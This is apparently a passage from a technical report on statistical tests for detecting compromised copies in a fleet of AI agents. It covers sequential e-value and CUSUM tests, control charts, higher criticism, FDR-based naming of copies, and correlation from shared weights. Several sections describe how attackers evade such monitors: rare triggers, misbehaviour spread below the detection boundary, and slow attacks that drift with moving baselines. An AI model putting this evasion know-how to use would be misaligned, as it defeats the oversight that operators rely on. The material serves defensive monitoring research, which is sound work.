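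The threshold comes from the theory of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis, here that the copy is normal, is true. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as the result of a bet. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every task. A flag multiplies the money by 3, and a task without one multiplies it by 0.98. If the copy is normal, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the bet is fair and nobody can expect to profit from it. Ville's inequality, from 1939, puts a limit on lucky streaks:

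P(money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The running total is the logarithm of the money, so a normal copy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 13.8 nats, however long the operator watches. Ordinary p-values don't come with this guarantee. An operator who recalculates one after every task and stops as soon as it drops below 5% will eventually raise an alarm on almost any normal copy. Ramdas and colleagues note that statisticians have warned against this practice since the 1940s.

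They also show that, when both flag rates are known, no other bet makes the money grow faster on average. The test therefore needs 1,050 tasks because the monitor is weak, and a better way of combining its flags would not help much. A monitor that flagged 10% of tasks on compromised copies would need only about 96. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator that decides in advance when to stop watching can use a threshold lower than 1/α. This slightly reduces the number of tasks needed.

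Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, adds a lower boundary at which the operator clears the copy. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) derives such a boundary from Ville's inequality too. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a compromised copy, the boundary is ln 0.05, or −3.0 nats. A normal copy reaches it after about 325 tasks on average.

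The operator will not know the flag rate of a compromised copy. If a test is designed for 3% and the true rate is below about 1.8%, the running total drifts downwards and may never raise the alarm. Ramdas and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to divide the initial stake among several possible rates. With an equal split among five rates, the running total is at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, lower than if the whole stake had been on the best of them. Making up that difference takes about 120 extra tasks if the true rate is 3% and 3% is one of the five. A mistake about the normal rate is more serious because it undermines the guarantee on false alarms. If normal copies actually draw flags on 1.1% of tasks instead of 1%, the bound on false alarms rises from one in a million to about eight in a million. A normal copy whose flag rate is 2% because its users bring it harder work will eventually set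 off the alarm.

Similar tests exist for language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) bets against the hypothesis that a model's behaviour has stayed the same, and *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential likelihood-ratio test to the steps of an agent's run.

### A copy compromised midway

A running total is slow to detect a takeover if the copy is normal at first. After 5,000 normal tasks, the total is about −46 nats. If an attacker then takes over the copy, the total needs about 3,500 tasks to return to zero and another 1,050 to reach the threshold. Wald's test would do even worse because it clears the copy early.

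CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by forgetting favourable evidence. Writing ℓₜ for the contribution of task t, the operator computes

Wₜ = max(Wₜ₋₁, 0) + ℓₜ

so a negative total is reset to zero before the next task. When both flag rates are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same frequency of false alarms, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) recall in *E-detectors*. But the guarantee is weaker than Ville's. A detector that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, and a threshold of 13.8 nats ensures only that the average wait for one is at least a million tasks. The fleet in the example completes 3 million tasks, so the guarantee allows up to three false alarms on average, though Shin and colleagues point out that the true number can be much lower.

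Shin and colleagues also mention a compromise that restores the lifetime guarantee. The operator places a new bet at every task but makes the stakes smaller and smaller, so that they sum to no more than one unit. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the attack. For a copy taken over after 5,000 normal tasks, with a stake of 1/[j(j + 1)] at task j, the three methods compare as follows:

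| Method | Guarantee for a normal copy | Average tasks from takeover to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running total from the first task | At most a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising an alarm | 4,550 |
| CUSUM | At least a million tasks, on average, before a false alarm | 1,050 |
| New bets with shrinking stakes | At most a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising an alarm | 2,340 |

Conformal p-values can replace likelihood ratios for signals where the ratio is unknown. The formula εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1, turns a p-value p into a bet that averages 1 if p is uniform. With ε = ½, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the stake by 16 and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, fed such bets into a CUSUM to detect camera images unlike the training data of a simulated car's braking system.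 They missed none of 92 episodes with heavy rain, raised at most 2 false alarms in 108 normal ones, and detected the rain in less than a second on average. They had tuned the thresholds for short delays, so results on new episodes might be worse.

### Rare triggers

These delays all hold only if a compromised copy misbehaves at a steady rate. If it misbehaves only when a trigger arrives, most of its tasks are normal and count as evidence in its favour. Suppose the monitor flags 3% of triggered tasks and 1% of the rest. If one task in ten contains the trigger, the copy's overall flag rate is 1.2%, and even a test designed for that rate needs about 73,000 tasks to reach 13.8 nats. At one task in a hundred, it needs nearly 7 million. Making triggers ten times rarer multiplies the delay by about a hundred because, for small differences in flag rate, the information per task is roughly proportional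 to the square of the difference. CUSUM does not help, because 54 tasks without a flag are enough to cancel one flag.

A monitor that hardly ever flags normal work does help. Suppose it flags one normal task in 100,000 and half of the triggered ones, and the trigger appears in one task in a thousand. Each flag then adds almost 4 nats of evidence, and the operator needs about 9,200 tasks, about nine of which contain the trigger. For rare misbehaviour, a monitor that detects a few blatant actions may therefore be more useful than one that responds weakly to many.

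### Control charts for agents

Factories have long monitored their machines with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) restates these charts in terms of p-values. For example, raising an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.001 or less gives one false alarm per thousand independent checks on average. Other 2026 work applies such charts to agents.

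Dubey's monitor is a CUSUM. A small network fitted only on healthy runs predicts measurements of an agent's next step, such as its wording, uncertainty and tool calls, and the CUSUM accumulates the prediction errors. Dubey collected 2,823 runs, many with deliberately introduced faults. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of those that had received a wrong document. The low rate for wrong documents is discouraging for detecting prompt injection, which also arrives in a document, although an agent that obeys an injected instruction may act more strangely than one that was merely given a wrong document. The CUSUM helped more when the run continued for longer after the fault. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than that of a simple distance score when at most three steps followed the fault, and 40 points higher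 when at least nine did.

The thresholds also transferred poorly here. On an outside collection of agent runs, the monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.75), but with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it caught only 4.8% of the failures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an alarm may mean the old calibration no longer applies and the operator has to rebuild it.

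Choosing a baseline is harder when agents learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which five agents questioned one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time. The chart tracked a single number summarising the whole group's behaviour. With limits fixed after an initial period, it raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on the latest 200 steps avoided most of these. The experiment then made one agent answer with a planted phrase, up to 75% of the time. When the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, the chart raised a clear alarm. When it took 800 steps, the moving limits drifted along with the attack, and the chart stayed mostly within them while the other agents' accuracy declined.

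Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a slow enough attack can always evade a chart whose baseline comes from recent data. Switching to a CUSUM does not fix this if its baseline also comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss some slow attacks. If the attacker cannot reach a trusted copy doing the same kind of work, comparing against that copy might reduce this trade-off, because its scores would move with legitimate change but not with the attack.

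Helm and colleagues' chart also covers only the group as a whole, so it cannot identify the agent responsible. They suggest a separate chart for each agent, but expect these to face the same trade-off, along with false alarms from running many tests at once.

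## Pooled tests when the copies are independent

An operator that tests each of 10,000 copies separately, with a p-value threshold of 1%, will raise about 100 false alarms even if no copy is compromised. A pooled test uses the same scores to check only whether any copy is compromised, so the operator can set a single false-alarm rate for the whole fleet. The best pooled test depends on how many copies the attacker controls and how far those copies' scores have shifted. The calculations below assume that the distribution of normal copies' scores is known and that these scores are independent, although they may not be if the copies share weights.

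### Sum, maximum and higher criticism

The sum test adds up all the scores. In the hypothetical fleet, 10,000 healthy copies collect an average of 30,000 flags in total, with a standard deviation of about 172. The 50 compromised copies add 300 flags, or 1.7 standard deviations. If the operator sets the alarm at 2.3 standard deviations above the average to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the test would detect the compromise only 28% of the time.

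If k of N independent copies each score μ standard deviations too high, the sum of all N scores rises by kμ/√N of its own standard deviations, because the noise in the sum grows only with √N. With 10,000 copies, √N is 100, so the sum is a good test when hundreds or thousands of copies are slightly off, but a poor one when the attacker controls a few dozen.

The maximum test uses only the most anomalous copy. With the Bonferroni correction, the operator raises the alarm if the smallest p-value in the fleet is at most α/N. Each normal copy has at most an α/N chance of reaching that threshold, so the chance that any of them does is at most N × α/N = α. In the example, a 1% false-alarm rate sets the threshold at one in a million, which takes 15 flags. A compromised copy has only a 3.9% chance of reaching 15, but with 50 compromised copies the chance that at least one does is 86%. The test also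 identifies a suspect copy, which the sum cannot do. Its weakness is that it ignores copies with 10 to 14 flags, however many there are.

Higher criticism is designed to notice such a crowd. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students in 1976 about a young psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested scoring the whole body of tests by comparing the two numbers:

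(11 − 12.5) / √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) = −0.43

A score of 2 or more would have suggested that the psychologist had found something. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended the idea from the 5% level to all levels at once. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, write p₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest, and compute

HC = max over i ≤ N/2 of √N · (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)]

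Each component is the number of copies with a p-value that small, minus the number expected in a healthy fleet, divided by the standard deviation of that number. The operator doesn't have to guess in advance where the excess will be. Flag counts take only a few values, so in the example one component per flag count is enough:

| Flags, at least | p-value | Copies expected if all are normal | Standard deviation | Copies expected with 50 compromised | Component |
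|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 1,838.9 | 38.74 | 1,877.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 327.5 | 17.80 | 365.7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.0036 | 36.0 | 5.99 | 63.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 10.2 | 3.20 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| 11 | 0.00026 | 2.6 | 1.63 | 17.2 | 9.0 |

The number of copies with ten or more flags rises from about 10 to about 31, an increase of more than six standard deviations, while the total number of flags rises by only 1%.

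The table stops at 11 flags because the most extreme p-values make the statistic unstable. In a healthy fleet, the smallest p-value is sometimes tiny by luck. The component based on it alone exceeds a large value t with probability about 1/t², so it exceeds 10 in about one healthy fleet in a hundred. Donoho and Jin recommend a modified version, HC⁺, that leaves out p-values of 1/N or less. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), reports simulated alarm levels for both versions. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the original needs a level of about 10 and HC⁺ about 4.0. For 0.1%, the levels are about 30 and 5.0. These levels hardly change between 1,000 and 125,000 tests, so an operator can use them without new simulations as the fleet grows. In the example, HC⁺ detects the compromise about 99% of the time.

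The next table compares the tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, on four versions of the 10,000-copy fleet. HC⁺ raises the alarm when its largest component exceeds 4.0.

| Compromised copies | Their flag rate | Sum test detects | Maximum test detects | Largest HC⁺ component, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 87% | 1% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 61% | 61% | 8.3 |
| 50 | 3% | 28% | 86% | 9.0 |
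| 2 | 10% | 2% | Nearly always | 1.2 |

With 100 compromised copies, HC⁺ detects the compromise at least 96% of the time, while each of the other tests misses it about 40% of the time. But HC⁺ misses two extremely abnormal copies, because it ignores the p-values that would reveal them. A sensible operator would run the maximum test alongside HC⁺ and give each test half of the permitted false-alarm rate.

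### The detection boundary

How weak can the signal be before every test fails? Donoho and Jin study this in a simplified model, building on earlier work by the statistician Yuri Ingster. The score of a normal copy follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fraction ε of the copies is compromised, and their scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ. The model ties both quantities to the size of the fleet:

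ε = N^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln N)

The exponent β measures how rare compromise is. In a fleet of 10,000, β = ½ means 100 compromised copies, β = ¾ means 10, and β = 1 means one. The parameter r measures how strongly compromise raises a copy's score. The highest of N normal scores is typically near √(2 ln N), or 4.3 in this fleet, so at r = 1 an average compromised copy's score is about as high as the highest normal one.

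As N grows, the problem switches sharply from impossible to solvable when r crosses the detection boundary:

r = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Above the boundary, the best test's false-alarm and miss probabilities both tend to zero. Below it, their sum tends to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A rough count explains the first formula. Suppose the operator counts the copies that score above √(2q ln N). Ignoring slowly changing factors, about N^(1−q) normal copies exceed this threshold, and their number varies by about the square root of that, N^((1−q)/2). For thresholds above μ, about N^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) compromised copies exceed it as well. Dividing the compromised copies by the chance variation gives N to the power

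½ + q/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

The compromise stands out if this exponent is positive. When r is below ¼, the exponent is largest at √q = 2√r, where it equals r − (β − ½). The best place to look is therefore at twice the shift, which is above the scores of most compromised copies. Few compromised copies score that high, but normal copies become rare even faster. When r is above ¼, the best place to look is near the top of the range of normal scores. In the running example, compromised copies score 3.5 standard deviations too high on average, so r = 0.66. This is above ¼, which is why the components in the first table keep growing up to the last row.

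Higher criticism reaches the boundary at every β without the operator knowing β or r. The maximum test works only when r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))², at every β. In a fleet of 10,000, this makes it as good as any test in the limit when up to about 10 copies are compromised, but worse than higher criticism when between 10 and 100 are. Fisher's test, which is also a sum, fails in the limit for any β above ½ with r up to 1.

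With 50 compromised copies out of 10,000, β is 0.575. The boundary then corresponds to a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, and the maximum test requires 1.5. Both figures are limits for very large N, and tests on a fleet of 10,000 perform well short of them. If the monitor in the example flagged 2% of tasks on compromised copies instead of 3%, the shift would be 1.7 standard deviations, which is above both figures. Yet the sum test would detect the compromise only 7% of the time and the maximum test 6%, and the largest component of HC⁺ would average 1.3.

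Donoho and Jin warn that the necessary sample sizes can become enormous close to the boundary. At β = ½ and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary, the expected component at the best threshold is 1.6 for a million tests, compared with a rough value of 2.3 for the maximum in a healthy sample. For ten billion tests, the values are 2.3 and 2.5. Results are better further from the boundary. When they shifted 1,000 scores out of a million by about two standard deviations, higher criticism clearly separated the compromised samples from the healthy ones.

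Real anomaly scores seldom follow a bell curve, and not all compromised copies deviate equally. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives the boundary for a much wider class of distributions and proves that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. If the shift varies from copy to copy, the boundary depends in the limit on the largest possible shift instead of the average one, so an attacker who is careless on a few copies gains little by being careful on the rest. Extra variability in the compromised copies' scores also helps the operator. By a formula that Cai and Wu quote for bell-shaped scores, 50 compromised copies in 10,000 would be detectable in the limit with no shift if their scores had a standard deviation more than about 1.5 times that of uncompromised copies.

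### Naming the compromised copies

Finding 31 copies above the ten-flag threshold is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong with the fleet, but about a third of those copies are normal, and only 21 of the 50 compromised copies are among them. An operator needs a much stronger signal to shut down the right copies than to raise an alarm.

Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, illustrate the difference with an internet provider that monitors its servers and wants to know whether any are failing, and then which. They compare three boundaries, which for 50 compromised copies in 10,000 give the following shifts:

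| Goal | Condition in the limit | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some copies are compromised | r > β − ½ | 1.2 |
| Name nearly all of them with few false names | r > β | 3.3 |
| Name exactly the right set | r > (1 + √(1 − β))² | 7.1 |

The middle condition arises because a useful threshold must be high enough that fewer normal copies than compromised ones exceed it. In this fleet, that threshold is about √(2 ln 200), or 3.3 standard deviations. Most compromised copies must also exceed it, so the shift must be at least that large. To identify the exact set of compromised copies, the lowest compromised score must exceed the highest normal one.

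For independent tasks with a steady flag rate, the shift grows with the square root of the number of tasks. In Gao and Stoev's example, with β = ¾, identifying most of the affected servers takes 3 times as many observations as detection, and identifying exactly the right ones takes 9 times as many as detection. For the hypothetical fleet's β, the multiples are about 8 and 36.

These limits are also optimistic for a fleet of 10,000. The shift in the running example is 3.5 standard deviations, slightly more than the 3.3 that should be enough to identify most of the compromised copies, yet no threshold comes close to identifying that many. This is partly because flag counts are skewed, so high counts are more common among normal copies than a bell curve would predict.

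The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses a threshold that limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of normal copies among those flagged. The operator picks a limit α, sorts the N p-values, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/N

and flags the k copies with the smallest p-values. Since about N·p₍ₖ₎ normal copies would have p-values that small, the rule keeps the estimated share of normal copies, N·p₍ₖ₎/k, at or below α. The estimates for the running example are:

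| Flags, at least | Normal copies expected | Copies on the list | Estimated share of normal copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 30.8 | 33% |
| 11 | 2.6 | 17.2 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 6% |

With a limit of 10%, the procedure would typically select the copies with 12 or more flags, which is about ten copies. Nearly all of them would be compromised, but 40 other compromised copies would be left running. With a limit of 20%, it would select 17 copies and still miss 35 compromised ones. Donoho and Jin describe the procedure as suited to signals that are rare but strong, whereas higher criticism targets signals that are both rare and weak. Benjamini–Hochberg has the same detection boundary as the maximum test when it is used only to decide whether any copies are compromised.

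Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR when conformal p-values are correlated through a shared calibration set, although this correlation can invalidate Fisher's test. The p-values are positively dependent in a strict sense, in that the higher the p-value of one normal copy, the higher the others tend to be. Under such dependence, the FDR stays at or below α times the share of normal copies in the fleet, which is 9.95% in the example, where α is 10%. The proof requires normal copies to be independent of one another apart from the shared calibration set, and the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

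The floor on conformal p-values is a more practical obstacle. With an FDR limit of 10%, flagging ten copies in a fleet of 10,000 requires at least 9,999 trusted scores, and even then all ten must outscore the entire calibration set. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) describes a worse shortage in gene editing, where selecting one candidate out of 2,000 would require 19,999 validated examples and a public dataset contains ten.

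If the trusted scores come from a different mix of tasks than current traffic, the operator can give more weight to the scores that most resemble that traffic. The FDR guarantee then no longer holds exactly. In an example from *Almost Controlled* (2026) with a 10% limit and n calibration scores, the FDR is about 0.1 + 0.188/√n. With 1,000 scores that is 10.6%, and the excess is small compared with the other uncertainties.

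A limit on the average share of false names does not limit the share in any particular list. In the example, the list of copies with 12 or more flags contains 0.6 normal copies on average, but about 13% of the time it contains at least two, and two is close to a fifth of the list. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) points out that an operator who gets few names at a limit of 5% and then tries 10% loses the guarantee. The paper's remedy is to simulate the joint distribution of the conformal p-values when all copies are normal. The operator can do this with random numbers because the distribution depends only on the ranks of the scores, not on their values. The simulations yield a curve that, with 90% confidence, caps the number of normal copies below every p-value threshold at once. Dividing the cap by the length of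 a list gives an upper bound on its share of false names, and the bound remains valid if the operator chooses the threshold after seeing the data.

A second round of measurements can help more than any choice of threshold. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) describes a method that uses part of a fixed measurement budget to measure every case roughly, discards those that score below the normal average, and uses the next part to measure only the rest. Each round removes about half of the normal cases and few of the anomalous ones, so later measurements become increasingly precise. With one round, the shift needed for detection or naming grows with √(ln N). With several rounds and the same total budget, detection needs only a constant shift, and naming needs a shift that grows arbitrarily slowly with N.

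Suppose the operator in the example monitors another 300 tasks from each copy that had six or more flags in the first round. That group contains about 825 normal and 44 compromised copies, so the extra monitoring is about 9% of the original amount. A threshold of nine flags on the new tasks alone then lists 27 copies, only three of them normal. The same threshold in the first round would have listed 63 copies, 36 of them normal. This works only if the compromise lasts into the second round. If a hijacked conversation has already ended, the operator would have to re-examine the old logs with a better monitor.

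### Counting compromised copies without naming them

An operator can also estimate how many copies are compromised, which is more informative than detecting that some are but less informative than identifying which ones. The number affects the response, because three compromised copies may justify an investigation, while three hundred may justify taking the model offline.

A rough version needs only one threshold, chosen in advance, which here is ten flags. In about 90% of healthy fleets, at most 14 copies reach it. If 31 copies do, the operator can be 90% confident that at least 17 of them are compromised, without knowing which. This estimate is cautious, because the fleet in the example has 50 compromised copies, about 21 of which reach the threshold.

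Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, developed a method that doesn't require choosing a single threshold. In principle, it tests every possible subset of the copies for the presence of a compromised copy. The true set of normal copies is one of these subsets, and a test at the 10% level wrongly rejects it at most 10% of the time. If it passes, the number of normal copies is at most the size of the largest subset that passes. So if the largest passing subset has 9,970 of 10,000 copies, we can be 90% confident that at least 30 are compromised. A fleet of 10,000 has far too many subsets to test one by one, but for many tests a mathematical shortcut gives the same answer quickly.

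The same reasoning applies to any part of the fleet, including one the operator picks after seeing the scores. For instance, the operator could find that at least 12 of the 200 copies in one data centre are compromised and take the whole data centre out of service.

This scheme works with any valid pooled test. One option is the average of the conformal p-values, which is equivalent to the classical Mann–Whitney test and resembles the sum test. Earlier work used higher criticism to get similar counts, but those counts require independent p-values, and conformal p-values are not independent. Magnani and colleagues use the data to choose among several tests and anomaly detectors. They show that trying them all and reporting the most striking result produces too many false alarms, and their method includes safeguards against this.

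In tests on sets of 10,000 particle collisions, some of them unusual, the method's lower bounds on the number of unusual collisions were much more informative than the number Benjamini–Hochberg flagged at an FDR of 10%. Physicists have less need than a fleet operator to worry about an adversary who adapts to the test, so the comparison shows what the statistics can do under favourable conditions.

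### Misbehaviour spread too thinly to detect

An attacker can also use the detection boundary, by keeping the compromise below it. No test helps there in a large fleet, because the scores of a compromised fleet and a healthy one have almost the same joint distribution. To detect the compromise, the operator would need a better monitor, more tasks per copy or some other source of information.

Suppose the monitor flags 3% of malicious tasks and 1% of all others, and the attacker makes each of the 50 copies misbehave on only half of its tasks. The copies' flag rate falls to 2%. At that rate, the sum and maximum tests rarely raise the alarm and the largest component of HC⁺ averages 1.3, so the attacker will probably complete 7,500 malicious tasks unnoticed. With four times as many tasks per copy, the shift would return to 3.5 standard deviations and the operator would probably detect the attack,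 but by then the attacker would have completed 30,000 malicious tasks.

A larger fleet makes a fixed number of compromised copies harder to find. In a fleet of a million, the original 50 copies, with a flag rate of 3%, would raise the total by 0.17 standard deviations. The maximum test would need 18 flags and would succeed 21% of the time, and the largest component of HC⁺ would average 2.1. If the attacker instead controlled the same share of the fleet, 5,000 copies, the total would be 17 standard deviations above normal, and the sum test alone would be enough to detect them.

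Operators of large fleets may therefore benefit from grouping copies by something an attack is likely to follow, such as data centre, software version or customer. If all 50 compromised copies were in one group of 1,000, that group's total would be 5.5 standard deviations above normal. A fleet of a million copies would have 1,000 such groups, and the Bonferroni correction for a 1% false-alarm rate would set the alarm level at about 4.3 standard deviations. The operator would probably detect the attack, provided it had chosen the groups before looking at the scores.

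## How shared weights break the independence assumption

Pooled tests work because errors mostly cancel across thousands of normal copies. This requires the errors to be independent, but copies of one model have the same weights, usually run the same software and often receive similar requests. Even a tiny correlation between their scores can set off an alarm in a healthy fleet. If the operator raises the threshold to prevent this, the test may miss a real compromise.

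### What identical copies have in common

Identical copies tend to make the same errors on the same input. If a model handles a certain kind of spreadsheet oddly, every copy that opens one will look odd.

The copies also share a baseline, which moves when the tasks or the software change. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to write shorter replies. Combined with other changes to the agent's standing instructions, this made its code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Several such changes had affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. No copy was compromised, but an anomaly score based on reply length would have shifted in every session that received the instruction. Drift can also affect only part of a fleet. In August 2025, according to Anthropic, a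 configuration error on servers with Google's chips occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Finally, the copies are vulnerable to the same attacks, so a jailbreak that works on one will probably work on the rest. This affects how many copies an attacker can compromise, in the worst case all of them, whereas shared errors and drift affect the scores of normal copies.

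These scores are correlated only because the operator is uncertain about what the copies share. Suppose it knew exactly how the weights, the software and each copy's inputs affect the scores. The only remaining uncertainty would be the random draws that pick each word, and servers make those separately, so the scores would be independent. In practice, the operator cannot calculate the normal flag rate from the weights, and the rate changes with the traffic. If S stands for these shared circumstances, the covariance of two scores is

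Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | S)] + Cov(E[Xᵢ | S], E[Xⱼ | S])

The first term is zero because the copies are independent once S is known. The second is positive whenever S moves both expected scores in the same direction.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured both effects in 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any given question, two copies' deviations from their model's average error had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03, so the copies were practically independent. Across questions, the errors of two copies typically had a correlation of 0.91, because a model that overestimated a quantity once tended to overestimate it every time. In the median case, the average of 30 copies' answers therefore had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's.

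The same data contain an example of drift. Some runs used a revised prompt, and when the researchers ignored which run an answer came from, the correlation on a given question rose to as much as 0.65 for one model.

### The one-factor model

A simple way to describe this dependence is the one-factor model. With scores scaled so that normal copies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score of copy i is

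Xᵢ = √ρ·F + √(1 − ρ)·eᵢ + shiftᵢ

The shared component F has the same value in every copy, and the noise eᵢ is specific to copy i. F and all the eᵢ are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shift is zero for a normal copy and positive for a compromised one. The square roots keep the variance of a score at ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Two copies have only F in common, so the correlation between their scores is √ρ·√ρ = ρ.

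The variance of the average score follows from adding up N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of ρ:

Var(mean) = [N + N(N − 1)ρ]/N² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Adding copies averages out the individual noise but not F, so the variance never falls below ρ. The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies whose average would be equally noisy:

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For positive ρ, the effective number of independent copies cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, 10,000 copies are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to about 100.

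A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice between any two copies. In the hypothetical fleet, it would arise if the normal flag rate varied from one 300-task period to the next with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. The table shows how different correlations affect the sum test.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the normal flag rate, in percentage points | Effective number of 10,000 copies | False alarms from a test designed for 1% | Power against 50 compromised copies at a corrected threshold |
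|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 0.006 | 5,000 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 909 | 24% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 99 | 41% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 10 | 47% | 1% |

Raising the threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but at ρ = 0.01 the test then detects the compromise barely more often than it raises a false alarm.

The effective number applies to averages and sums, not to comparisons between copies. The shared term F cancels in the difference Xᵢ − Xⱼ, so subtracting the fleet's average from each score removes F.

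Fleets with the same ρ can also behave very differently. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a model in which all agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. At ρ = 0.01, the effective number of 10,000 copies is again 99. But on average, the copies are independent in 99 periods out of 100, and the whole fleet moves together in the other. An operator that watches for 50 periods has a 60% chance of never seeing the fleet move together.

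In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) similarly argue that the safety of a committee of AI agents that approves actions depends on how many members might endorse the same bad action in the rare worst cases, and that adding members helps only if it reduces that number. The correlation between members' errors may also depend on the situation. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models and allowed the dependence between errors to differ between good and bad cases. Their model explained 97% of the variation in committee losses on new cases, compared with 84% for a model that assumed independence. A correlation estimated under ordinary conditions may therefore be a poor guide to unusual situations.

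### A small drift looks like an attack

Suppose no copy in the hypothetical fleet is compromised, but users start bringing slightly harder work, and every copy's flag rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. The next table compares this increase with the original attack on 50 copies.

| | Healthy fleet, 1.0% | 50 copies compromised | Healthy fleet, 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected flags in total | 30,000 | 30,300 | 36,000 |
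| Copies with five or more flags | 1,839 | 1,877 | 2,931 |
| Copies with ten or more flags | 10 | 31 | 38 |
| Largest component of HC⁺ | Usually below 4 | 9 | 28 |
| Chance that some copy has 15 or more flags | 0.5% | 86% | 5% |

The drift adds 6,000 flags, about 35 times the standard deviation of 172 for independent copies, so the sum test is certain to raise the alarm. HC⁺ also reacts more strongly to the drift than to the attack. An operator that used the ten-flag threshold to count compromised copies would conclude, with 90% confidence, that there were at least 24 when there were none.

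The maximum test is least affected by the drift, because a small drift rarely pushes any single copy to 15 flags. The drift raises the number of copies with five or more flags by almost 1,100, whereas the attack raises it by fewer than 40. An operator could use this difference to distinguish drift from an attack on a few copies, but not from a subtle attack that raised the flag rate of every copy by the same amount.

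The operator could try to include drift in the null distribution by estimating ρ from past logs. For example, if the total's standard deviation across periods is about 1,740 flags instead of 172, ρ is about 0.01. But each period provides only one value of F, however many copies are running. Thirty periods of logs contain 300,000 scores from individual copies but only 30 fleet totals, so a conformal p-value for the total could not fall below 1/31, or 3.2%. To reach 1%, the operator would need 99 past periods with no compromise and no lasting change in the traffic.

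### Higher criticism in correlated noise

*Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) studies a long series of scores in which neighbours are strongly correlated and distant scores are independent. A fleet's scores could have a similar structure if copies with the same hardware or software version formed clusters.

If the correlation extends over about n^κ neighbours in a series of n scores, higher criticism behaves as though the scores formed n^(1−κ) independent blocks, with identical scores inside each block. For 10,000 scores and κ = 0.4, there are about 250 blocks of 40. When one score crosses a threshold by chance, about 40 tend to cross it together, and a test that assumes independence will wrongly count them as separate anomalies. The alarm level must therefore grow roughly in proportion to n^(κ/2), a factor of about 6 here.

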